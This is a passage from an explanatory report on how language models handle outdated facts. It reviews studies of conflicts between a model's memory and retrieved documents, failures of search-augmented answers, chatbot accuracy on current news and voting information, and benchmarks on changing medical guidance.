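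An answer is a preference if the model can recover the newer fact but gives the older one more weight. Adding a date to the question takes little effort and may be enough to get the newer answer. But the date has to fall within the period the training data covers, as it did in Hossain and colleagues' experiments. Today's date is usually later than the cutoff, and such a date may not bring out even the latest name the model could have learned, as the question about Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 shows.

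In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model never learned the new answer or learned it but still gives the old one. Hossain and colleagues' test compares the probabilities of the older and newer names, so only someone who already knows the right answer can run it. Retrieval can help without a diagnosis, because a current document supplies the newer name in both cases, though the model still has to use it.

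## What does a model do when documents contradict its memory or each other?

Since 2021, researchers have tested how models handle context-memory conflicts, like the one between the March 2026 model and the government's biography of Burnham. Early results disagreed, largely because researchers wrote the contradicting documents in different ways. Later experiments suggest that models usually follow a single clear document but have more trouble when a search returns several pages that disagree.

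### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by taking a passage containing the answer to a question and replacing every mention of the answer with another name, usually of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so a model that follows the passage should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

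The team kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then calculated a memorisation ratio,

M = p(original) / [p(original) + p(substitute)],

where p(original) is the share of answers that give the old name and p(substitute) the share that give the new one. Answers that give some third name don't affect the ratio, though there were many of them.

The team mainly tested versions of T5, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, that it had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. One model, trained on questions people had typed into Google, still gave the original name up to 20% of the time. A model trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Models gave the original name most often on questions they had seen in training, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones.

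The passages were partly to blame. When the researchers read a sample, they picked out the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages, compared with 91% of the originals. A reader who knows some history might also disregard a passage about a war with Taiwan. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models several passages instead of one. Some memorisation (2% to 15%) remained even when they altered every passage. When they altered only some, the model favoured the original answer.

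### Coherent false passages

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models ignored swapped passages because the passages made little sense. In one of their examples, a swap turns London into the capital of the USA but leaves the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." anyway. They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch, in four steps:

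1. Ask the model under test a question closed-book, and have it write down its answer with some supporting background.
2. Choose a different answer, and have ChatGPT write a passage in support of it.
3. Use a separate program to check that each passage really supports its answer.
4. Show the model its own background passage, and drop the question if the model now changes its answer.

The last step removes answers the model held only weakly. One of the resulting passages names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace there and an official government website.

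The models usually followed passages like this one. Xie and colleagues took many of their questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about named people, places and works. When the context held two passages against the memorised answer and none for it, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The highest among the eight models was 15.8%. So models seem a good deal more likely to follow a document if it is coherent. This helps when the document reports a real change, but it also means that models will often follow a well-written hoax.

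The ratio rose steeply once the context also contained support for the memorised answer:

| Passages for and against the memorised answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

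Xie and colleagues describe this as a strong confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. GPT-4 fits that description because it kept its memorised answer half the time even when the passages against it outnumbered those for it two to one. The case is weaker for the other models. With one passage on each side, an unbiased reader would choose the memorised answer 50% of the time. ChatGPT chose it less often than that, and seven of the eight models chose it between 43% and 59% of the time.

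GPT-4's preference may have another explanation. Each model wrote the passage supporting its own answer, but ChatGPT wrote the opposing passage for both, so GPT-4 was comparing its own writing with a weaker model's. ChatGPT, which was comparing only its own writing, showed no preference with one passage on each side but did show one with two on each side.

The order of the passages mattered more than memory in some models. Llama 2 7B gave its memorised answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when the opposing passage came first, because it favoured the last passage. With such a model, a search engine's ranking could determine the answer to a question such as who is prime minister. Order hardly affected GPT-4, but the popularity of the subject did, and it kept its memorised answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects. This agrees with the exposure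 explanation given earlier, and suggests that the model may keep outdated answers about well-known subjects such as prime ministers.

### Real documents and wrong memories

In most of these experiments, the document was false. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested cases where the model was wrong and a genuine document was right. They asked models questions from six existing datasets without any documents and discarded every question the model got right. They also discarded answers that the document didn't contradict, such as ones that were too broad. Then they asked the remaining questions again with the document in the context.

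The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Llama 2 7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, both changed to the correct answer about 77% of the time. In the remaining fifth or so of cases, they misread the document and gave a different wrong answer, which was about ten times as common as keeping the old one.

Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory when that answer also appeared in the document. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. For example, when asked for the main performer at the 2016 Super Bowl half-time show, a model answered "Beyoncé" from memory. It gave the same answer after reading a document that described Coldplay as the main act and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared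 with 5% to 28% of all cases.

To test whether mentioning a model's wrong answer in a document makes the model keep it, the researchers added that answer after each document, following the words "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B then kept its wrong answer in 6.6% to 12.5% of cases. When the researchers instead blanked out part of the wrong answer wherever it appeared, the models kept it less often, but their accuracy mostly fell slightly, so they were giving other wrong answers. Some of these failures probably occur because the model misreads the document and falls back on its memorised answer.

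Parametric bias is a particular problem when one person succeeds another. A report of Burnham's appointment will nearly always mention Starmer, so the page that should correct the model also contains its old answer. The Copilot response that named Francis as the current pope may be an example, since the article it linked to contains his name many times.

The low figures from Kortukov and colleagues may also understate how often models stick to stale answers when a document contradicts them. Most of the wrong answers in their data had never been right. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, when it was cholera. A model should give up a half-guess like this more readily than "Prime Minister Keir Starmer", which appeared thousands of times in its training data. Kortukov and colleagues kept every wrong answer that contradicted the document, including the weakly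 held kind that Xie and colleagues filtered out.

### Does it matter whether the fact can change?

A sensible reader believes a report of a new prime minister more readily than a report that France has moved its capital. If models did the same, they would accept most real updates and still resist many false ones. Two studies from 2024 tested whether models make this distinction and reached opposite conclusions.

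Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found in *MuLan* that context changed a model's answer more easily when the fact was one that can change, such as who holds an office. They could also use a probe to tell from a model's internal representations whether a fact was changeable. But Marjanović and colleagues, using their DynamicQA test, found that changeable facts were harder to update.

*Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both studies and then applied each method to the other's data. Both original results held up. MuLan's method gives the model a prompt of the form "Imagine that [altered fact]", followed by the start of a sentence for it to complete. With this prompt, Llama 2 Chat switched to the altered fact for 52% of changeable facts and 39% of fixed ones. DynamicQA's method uses Wikipedia passages in which the researchers have replaced the answer,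 and the same model adopted the passage's answer for 58% of changeable facts and 73% of fixed ones.

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. In MuLan's dataset, changeable facts were easier to update than static ones with either method, but in DynamicQA's they were harder to update for three of the four models when Dey and colleagues used MuLan's method. This is probably because DynamicQA uses Wikipedia edit counts to decide which facts are changeable. Of its 2,495 "temporal" facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, only one more than the count for static facts, and the extra edit may just have corrected a name. Some of the questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't normally change after its release.

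MuLan's result did not hold across model sizes when Dey and colleagues ran its test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The model with 4 billion parameters switched more often on changeable facts (47% against 38%). In the models with 1 and 12 billion parameters, the rates for the two kinds of fact were within a percentage point of each other. Dey and colleagues conclude that it remains an open question whether context reliably resolves such conflicts.

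MuLan's results are also limited because its prompt tells the model to imagine something, which the model can do without judging whether the claim is likely. The replacement names were random too, so an altered fact about an office-holder could be as implausible as one about a capital. Neither test shows that a model finds a new prime minister more believable than a new capital.

### Pages from different dates

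Web search usually returns several pages, often with different dates. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of this situation, with 96,124 question-answer pairs and a mock search engine containing both current and historical documents. Outdated documents made models prone to confident wrong answers. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or irrelevant results. Giving models more computing time to reason often didn't help. One part of the test, LongSeal, supplies a fixed set of documents for each question, so its results don't depend on what a search engine returns that day.

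These tests measured how often models fail, but not at what point they fail. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of tests called TREK to look for that point. Its 144 questions about fast-changing facts come from three existing collections: 49 from FreshQA, 31 from InfoDeepSeek and 64 from SealQA. Most require a model to combine information from several pages. The table gives results for some of the models, all set to reason at length.

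| Model | Closed-book | With search | With search, SealQA questions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.4, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, could answer nearly half of the questions from memory. Its knowledge cutoff is the end of August 2025, and at least 117 of the questions concern 2025 or earlier, which helps explain the result. Search raised GPT-5.4's score by 21.5 percentage points. The best score on the SealQA questions was only 56.2%, but a low score was to be expected because their writers had revised each question until leading models consistently failed it.

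### Finding the stage at which an answer fails

Hu and colleagues divide failures by the stage at which they occur. In a pre-retrieval failure, the model writes a poor search query, for instance one with the wrong year. In a retrieval failure, the query is reasonable but the search doesn't return the necessary page. After retrieval, the model can fail through distraction, when other pages lead it to a wrong answer, or through interpretation, when it gets the answer wrong even with only the correct pages, perhaps because it misreads a table.

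To assign a failure to a stage, they first check whether the search results included the pages known to contain the answer, or other pages with the same information. If not, a second model judges whether the queries were adequate. They then run the original model again, with up to two different contexts:

1. The model gets only the correct pages. If it still fails, the failure counts as interpretation, and the test stops.
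2. If it succeeds, it gets the correct pages together with everything else from the original search. If it now fails, the failure counts as distraction.

If the original search missed a correct page, the researchers add it for the second run. A single wrong answer can therefore have two labels, for example when the model missed the right page in the first run and can't recognise it among the others in the second.

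They first excluded errors that weren't the model's fault, such as those where the test's reference answer was wrong or out of date. Among the reviewed failures of GPT-5.4, 88.9% involved a problem after retrieval and 27.8% a problem before or during it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main cause, though interpretation errors became more common on harder questions. Two people checked 94 failures by hand and largely agreed with the automatic labels.

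The percentages and significance tests are based on small samples, 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The 88.9% for GPT-5.4 also includes cases where the researchers had to add the right page. GPT-5.4 had found the necessary evidence itself in 13 of its 18 failures, and Gemini had in 20 of its 26. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so in some cases it may have passed the first rerun and failed the second by chance. Even so, both models usually had the evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

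### Why the newest page is not always the right one

Hu and colleagues also examined the documents in HoH and LongSeal, and found a weakness in both. The test-makers had surrounded the correct page with distractors, pages that support a different answer, and nearly all of the distractors were older than the correct page. If t(d) is the date of page d, and g is the correct page, then

t(d) < t(g) for nearly every distractor d.

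A simple program could therefore score well by copying the answer from the page with the latest date, without judging whether the page was relevant to the question. A model that does the same will appear able to resolve conflicts.

Their example concerns the record for the most Grammy awards for Album of the Year. A page from before February 2024 has two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, tied on four wins each. That page is out of date, and choosing a newer one avoids the error. But choosing the newest page, from 2026, leads to a wrong answer. It correctly lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, but the question covers everyone who shares in the award, including engineers. A similar error could occur with the prime minister question if a search returned a very recent article about the prime minister of Canada.

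To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues built fixed sets of documents for the same 144 questions. One set adds up to 20 outdated pages to the correct ones. Another replaces about half of these with pages that answer a slightly different question, preferably newer ones, and keeps the total number of pages roughly the same.

| Pages in the context | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
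| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Correct and outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Correct, outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by about six percentage points. Off-target pages lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by another nine points, though with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 16.7. Qwen lost only two more points. The much larger losses in the study came from false pages that the researchers planted, which lowered both models' scores to between 34% and 43%. So the evidence that older tests are too easy depends heavily on planted pages, and is weaker for pages that search engines return.

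The number of outdated pages made no clear difference. On the 64 SealQA questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 62.5% with five outdated pages and 57.8% with twenty, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The position of the correct page didn't matter much either, whereas order had strongly affected Llama 2 7B three years earlier.

The models seem to rely on dates. When the researchers swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Using dates is reasonable, but a model that depends on them will make mistakes when a page has no date or a misleading one.

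### Does retrieval or reasoning fail?

Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning after retrieval is now the main bottleneck. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about same-day BBC stories and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They attribute over 70% of the errors to retrieval, and report that a chatbot that retrieved a correct source almost always extracted the correct answer. The two results are easier to reconcile because the studies used different questions and models and defined retrieval failure differently.

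The BBC questions are usually about one detail in one recent article, such as when and where on VIP Road in the Indian city of Kanpur a Lamborghini crashed. A few hours after the story appears, few pages contain the answer and outdated versions have had little time to build up. The main difficulty is finding the article, because the model then only needs to copy out the time and place. TREK's questions often require several pages, and older versions of the facts may have been online for years. GPT-5.4 mini got 29% of these questions wrong even when given only the correct pages.

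The two teams also distinguish retrieval from reasoning differently. Suzgun and colleagues count an answer based on the wrong source as a retrieval failure, while Hu and colleagues check whether the necessary information appeared anywhere in the search results. Suppose a search returns the right article and a similar one about another crash, and the chatbot takes its answer from the second. Suzgun and colleagues might call this a retrieval failure, but Hu and colleagues would call it distraction. Suzgun and colleagues describe the underlying problem as "evidence binding", or tying an answer to the specific statement and source that the question requires. That definition covers some of what Hu and colleagues would call reasoning.

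Hu and colleagues also analysed the failures of only the two highest-scoring systems in their study, whereas the 70% figure covers all six chatbots. The six chatbots' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini. Because they all got the same questions, these accuracies imply that GPT-4o mini made about 43% of all the errors and GPT-5 another 21%. The 70% figure therefore largely reflects the two weakest systems, and the proportion could be different for the strongest.

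Both studies also show that search quality matters. Without web search, accuracy on the BBC questions fell by 31% to 46%. In TREK, GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's search tool, 41.0% with Tavily, a commercial search service, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The last two scores are below the 48.6% it scored without search, so poor search results can make a model less accurate than it is from memory alone. The finding that reasoning is the bottleneck applies to systems that already have good search, on questions where old and new pages compete. For questions about that morning's news, finding the right page is still the first difficulty.

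## How accurate are chatbots about current events?

Two large studies measured different things, and their results look very different. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the best chatbot correctly answered 95.6% of questions about that day's news. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they graded. Neither team set out to count out-of-date answers, but their error counts and examples give some idea of how often a chatbot with web search repeats something that used to be true.

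### Questions about that day's news

For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top stories from six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Every day they had Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six chatbots they were testing, write 25 multiple-choice questions per service in that service's language, for a total of 2,100. Each question gave the day's date and asked for one detail from a story, such as a figure or a place. The four wrong options were plausible, such as a number close to the correct one. All six chatbots answered each question the same day with web search on.

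| Chatbot | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage on questions it wrote, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The team had no human score for comparison because it couldn't organise human readers in time each day.

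Multiple choice makes the task easier. On 6 April 2026 the team asked one day's questions both with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. The three language models that graded the written answers marked replies such as "I could not find..." as wrong, so some of the drop may come from abstentions, which do less harm than false answers.

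### What search adds

The team also asked the chatbots the US & Canada questions with search turned off. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4 had the largest drop, going from 0.8 to 12.2 errors a day out of 25 questions.

It may seem odd that a model could answer half of these questions from memory, since every model's knowledge cutoff was over a year old. Guessing explains part of it. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among five options for the rest, its accuracy is

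a = k + (1 − k)/5.

For accuracies of 51% and 61%, k is 39% and 51%. Those values are still high, but many of the questions were not really about new events. One question, based on a report about a murder-for-hire case, was which part of the Indian government houses the country's foreign intelligence service. The answer, the Cabinet Secretariat, has been the same for decades. Another was about the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, which ended in 2003. A model can also rule out unlikely options without knowing the answer. The closed-book scores are therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows about the latest news. Questions about a new appointment or death toll will depend on search more than the average suggests.

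### The Indian mariners question

The six chatbots together made 1,497 errors. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort these into eight types and used the majority label. The most common type was retrieval failure (38.8% of errors), in which the search returned nothing useful or too little. The second was source divergence (32.7%), in which the chatbot found a page on the right subject but with different details from the article the question was based on.

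One example of source divergence is a question in Hindi from 9 February 2026 about what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian.

1. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave the figure as 7%, so this was the gold answer, the one the test counted as correct.
2. GPT-5 searched the web and found the shipping news site Sagar Sandesh, which gave about 10%. English-language shipping reports commonly put the figure at 10% to 12%.
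3. The options included both 7% and 10%. GPT-5 chose 10%, in line with the page it had found, and the test marked it wrong.

GPT-5 reported its source's figure accurately. Its answer may have been no worse than the BBC's, because the sources may have counted different groups of seafarers or used figures from different years. The question didn't mention the BBC article or specify a source. A user who asked it would have received a defensible figure, but no indication that other sources disagree. The published examples include several similar cases. The BBC reported about six million viewers for *Dawson's Creek*, for example, while Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season and was marked wrong. Some of the chatbots' recorded errors are therefore disagreements between sources, although the examples don't show how many.

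Other cases of source divergence look more like stale answers. On 17 February, a multiple-choice question in Arabic asked how many residents the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods in late January. BBC Arabic reported about 180,000. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, which were probably early counts, and chose 10,000 because 50,000 was not among the options. The floods happened long after the model's cutoff, so the old number came from its search results.

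Only 27 errors, or 1.8%, were labelled as confused timeframes and outdated information, which is about 0.2% of all 12,600 answers. The team considers this too low, because each wrong answer could have only one label and confusion over dates often occurs within source divergence. The figures for smaller categories are also rough, since all three judges agreed on just 54.5% of the errors. In another 8.2% of errors, a chatbot retrieved evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs, which resembles the context-memory conflicts described above. Gemini 3 Pro did this most, in 21.2% of its errors.

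The test's design also reduces the number of stale answers, because questions about same-day stories mostly test whether a chatbot can find a new fact, and much less often whether it will replace an old one.

### Why Hindi scored lowest

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English, so the chatbots don't have a general problem with other languages. They also write fluent Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the low Hindi scores to retrieval, because the chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English pages with different details, as in the mariners example. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, though it received only 3.1% of citations.

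Two features of the study may exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more stories on local affairs, transport and education, topics on which the chatbots were less accurate in every language. The team also sent all its queries from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, so someone asking from Delhi might get better results.

Access to the BBC also varied. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it, while GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers and Grok 4 in 28.5%. Most of the chatbots were therefore searching other sites for details from BBC stories. They could still answer correctly if they found the fact there, but details from local stories are harder to find elsewhere.

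### Questions that contain a mistake

People who misremember the news can ask questions that contain a false premise. To test how chatbots handle such questions, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions from the US & Canada service, added a sixth option such as "None of the above", and gave them to four of the chatbots. One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at the age of 84 and asked for his birth name. In fact, his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, had died. GPT-5 answered "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr." and didn't point out that Jackson Jr. was alive.

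| Chatbot | Correct answers | False premise noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On ordinary questions from the same days, these four chatbots scored between 88% and 96%. The second column shows how often each chatbot flagged or corrected the false claim in its reasoning. Claude flagged or corrected most of the false claims but often still chose a wrong option. This is more useful than its score suggests, because a warning that the question contains an error helps the user even if the final choice is wrong.

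The scoring was also strict about attribution. One altered question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The 53% figure in the BBC article came from another organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that answered 53% scored nothing. Because the test used only 100 questions over four days, all in English, the team regards the results as suggestive.

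Users with out-of-date knowledge will ask questions with false premises without meaning to. Somebody who missed the news in July 2026 might reasonably ask, "What did Prime Minister Starmer announce this week?" A chatbot that accepts the premise may search for Starmer's announcements and find plenty of old ones. The altered questions mostly mixed up people and details, so the scores don't measure how well chatbots handle a premise that used to be true. Such a premise might well be harder to catch, because the model's memory and many web pages support it.

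### What journalists found in written answers

The broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study used 30 questions based on what their audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

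The study's 271 journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged every answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing links and links that didn't support the claim. Accuracy problems followed at 20% and missing context at 14%. These figures overlap because an answer can have several problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, nearly all of them with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

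The accuracy figure includes misquotations. The published counts for each chatbot imply that 464 of the 2,709 answers, or about 17%, had a significant factual error other than a misquotation. The report lists outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini all named Francis as pope after his death in April 2025. ChatGPT also called Olaf Scholz the chancellor of Germany about three weeks after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and Jens Stoltenberg the head of NATO, a post he had left in October 2024. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. Asked who had won Portugal's parliamentary elections, Copilot described the 2024 elections instead of those held the month before.

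Some of these errors happened even though the chatbot had a current page. In late spring 2025, Gemini described a second term for Donald Trump as something that might happen, even though it cited a White House page that had the correct information.

The journalists found more problems with questions on changing facts. Of the answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", 47% had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck in March, and the death toll was no longer rising quickly by the time of the test, but reports from every stage of the count were still online. Changing facts can't be the only reason for the problems, because the chatbots also did badly on questions that call for judgment, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

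The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four chatbots in December 2024. Between that study and the BBC's part of the new one, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The first round had only 362 answers and the second 237, so the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance. The first round also used different questions and some paid versions of the chatbots. When the EBU published the 2025 results, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

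### Why 95% and 45% can both be right

The best of six chatbots chose the correct answer 95.6% of the time. Four chatbots gave written answers, and 45% of those answers had at least one serious fault of any kind.

| | Suzgun and colleagues | EBU and BBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | One detail from a story published that day | A common question about a running story |
| Answer | One of five options | Free text with sources |
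| Counts as a failure | Wrong option | Serious fault in accuracy, sourcing, context or use of opinion |
| Date of the answers | February 2026 | May and June 2025 |
| Failures, best to worst chatbot | 4% to 31% | 30% to 76% |

A wrong link doesn't affect a chatbot's score in the first test, but in the second it can make an otherwise correct answer count as a failure. Such failures account for much of the 45%, so it is fairer to compare the first test's results with the 20% of answers in the second that had serious inaccuracies.

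Length matters as well. If an answer contains n separate claims and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − pⁿ.

If a chatbot gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one error. The true figure for serious errors would be lower, because errors tend to occur together, for example when the chatbot has relied on one bad page, and many are too minor to mislead anyone. Even so, a long answer can easily contain a mistake.

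When the chatbots in the first test had to write their answers, they got about 29% wrong, compared with 20% in the second test. The higher error rate doesn't mean they are less accurate than the older chatbots, because the BBC questions asked for obscure details and allowed only one answer, and the graders counted it as an error when a chatbot admitted it couldn't answer.

### Tests from the second half of 2026

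Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, and on GPT-5 by the time they published. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so GPT-5's 85.0% was not the best that OpenAI could do even in February 2026. The three companies whose models came first, third, fourth and fifth in that test have since released newer ones, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two later projects give some evidence on more recent chatbots.

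Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a test in which the charity puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Its staff grade the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Timeliness covers both whether the information is current and whether the answer accounts for the possibility that it is out of date. This improves on the broadcasters' grading, which had no separate score for outdated facts.

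Full Fact's first results, in the report introduced earlier, cover 22 questions and ten weeks of daily answers. The questions range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or did not recognise that a policy or figure had changed. Full Fact warns that this can have real consequences where people's rights or entitlements are involved. Several chatbots also made a similar mistake about place, giving rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

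Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are out of date in general, but asking them every day for ten weeks can reveal changes that a single-day test would miss. If a policy changes during that period, the daily record can show when each chatbot first gives the new version and whether it later returns to the old one.

A developer's instructions could partly determine whether a chatbot warns that its knowledge may be old. Suzgun and colleagues compared two published system prompts. Grok's tells the model that it has "no strict knowledge cutoff". Claude's gives a cutoff date and instructs the model to warn users that its answer may be outdated and direct them to web search. Grok's prompt seems risky if search is off, because Grok 4 lost more accuracy without search than any other chatbot. The comparison doesn't show that the prompts caused any difference in accuracy,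 because the models and search tools also differ.

Voting rules are a harder test than most news because they vary by place and an answer a few days out of date can be useless. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search services on voters' questions. It did this for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about the day of the election. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

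Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven services answered the same number of questions, the other four must have been wrong about 7% of the time. Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question, which suggests that the correct information was usually available online. The published figures don't separate old rules from invented ones. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, so anyone who relied on them could have registered too late.

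## What goes wrong when medical guidance changes?

New medical advice often differs from the old only in a detail, such as which patients should get a treatment. An out-of-date medical answer is therefore harder to spot than an answer that names a former prime minister. Three tests measure how models handle such changes and give them different amounts of help. In MedChangeQA, models answer from memory. In TempoMed-Bench, each question names a guideline and its year, and some models can search. In ChronoEvo, the revised guidance is in the model's context.

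### Answering from memory

Vladika and colleagues built MedChangeQA from 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. Reviewers had changed their conclusion on 512 of them. That is a higher proportion than in the Cochrane studies described earlier, partly because some questions had as many as nine reviews. Each conclusion is labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A model is given only the question and picks a label.

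One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers concluded that researchers still needed to run large, proper trials, so the label was "not enough information". By 2019 they thought the drugs may reduce the risk for children who had already had an infection, so the label changed to "supported". But they added that the benefit may be small and that doctors must weigh it against the growth of resistant bacteria. The labels make the change look larger than it was, and a cautious doctor might treat a child the same way after reading either review.

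Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, gave the outdated label on 32.0% to 40.6% of the questions. These rates are weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than they look, because random guessing among the three labels would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Over 512 questions, guessing would usually pick it 29% to 37% of the time. Only GPT-4o, Mistral 24B and DeepSeek V3 were clearly above that range.

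A model's general caution also affects the figure. The outdated label was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model that always gave that answer would appear 46% outdated without knowing any medicine. A fairer measure is the average recall over the three labels,

R = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3,

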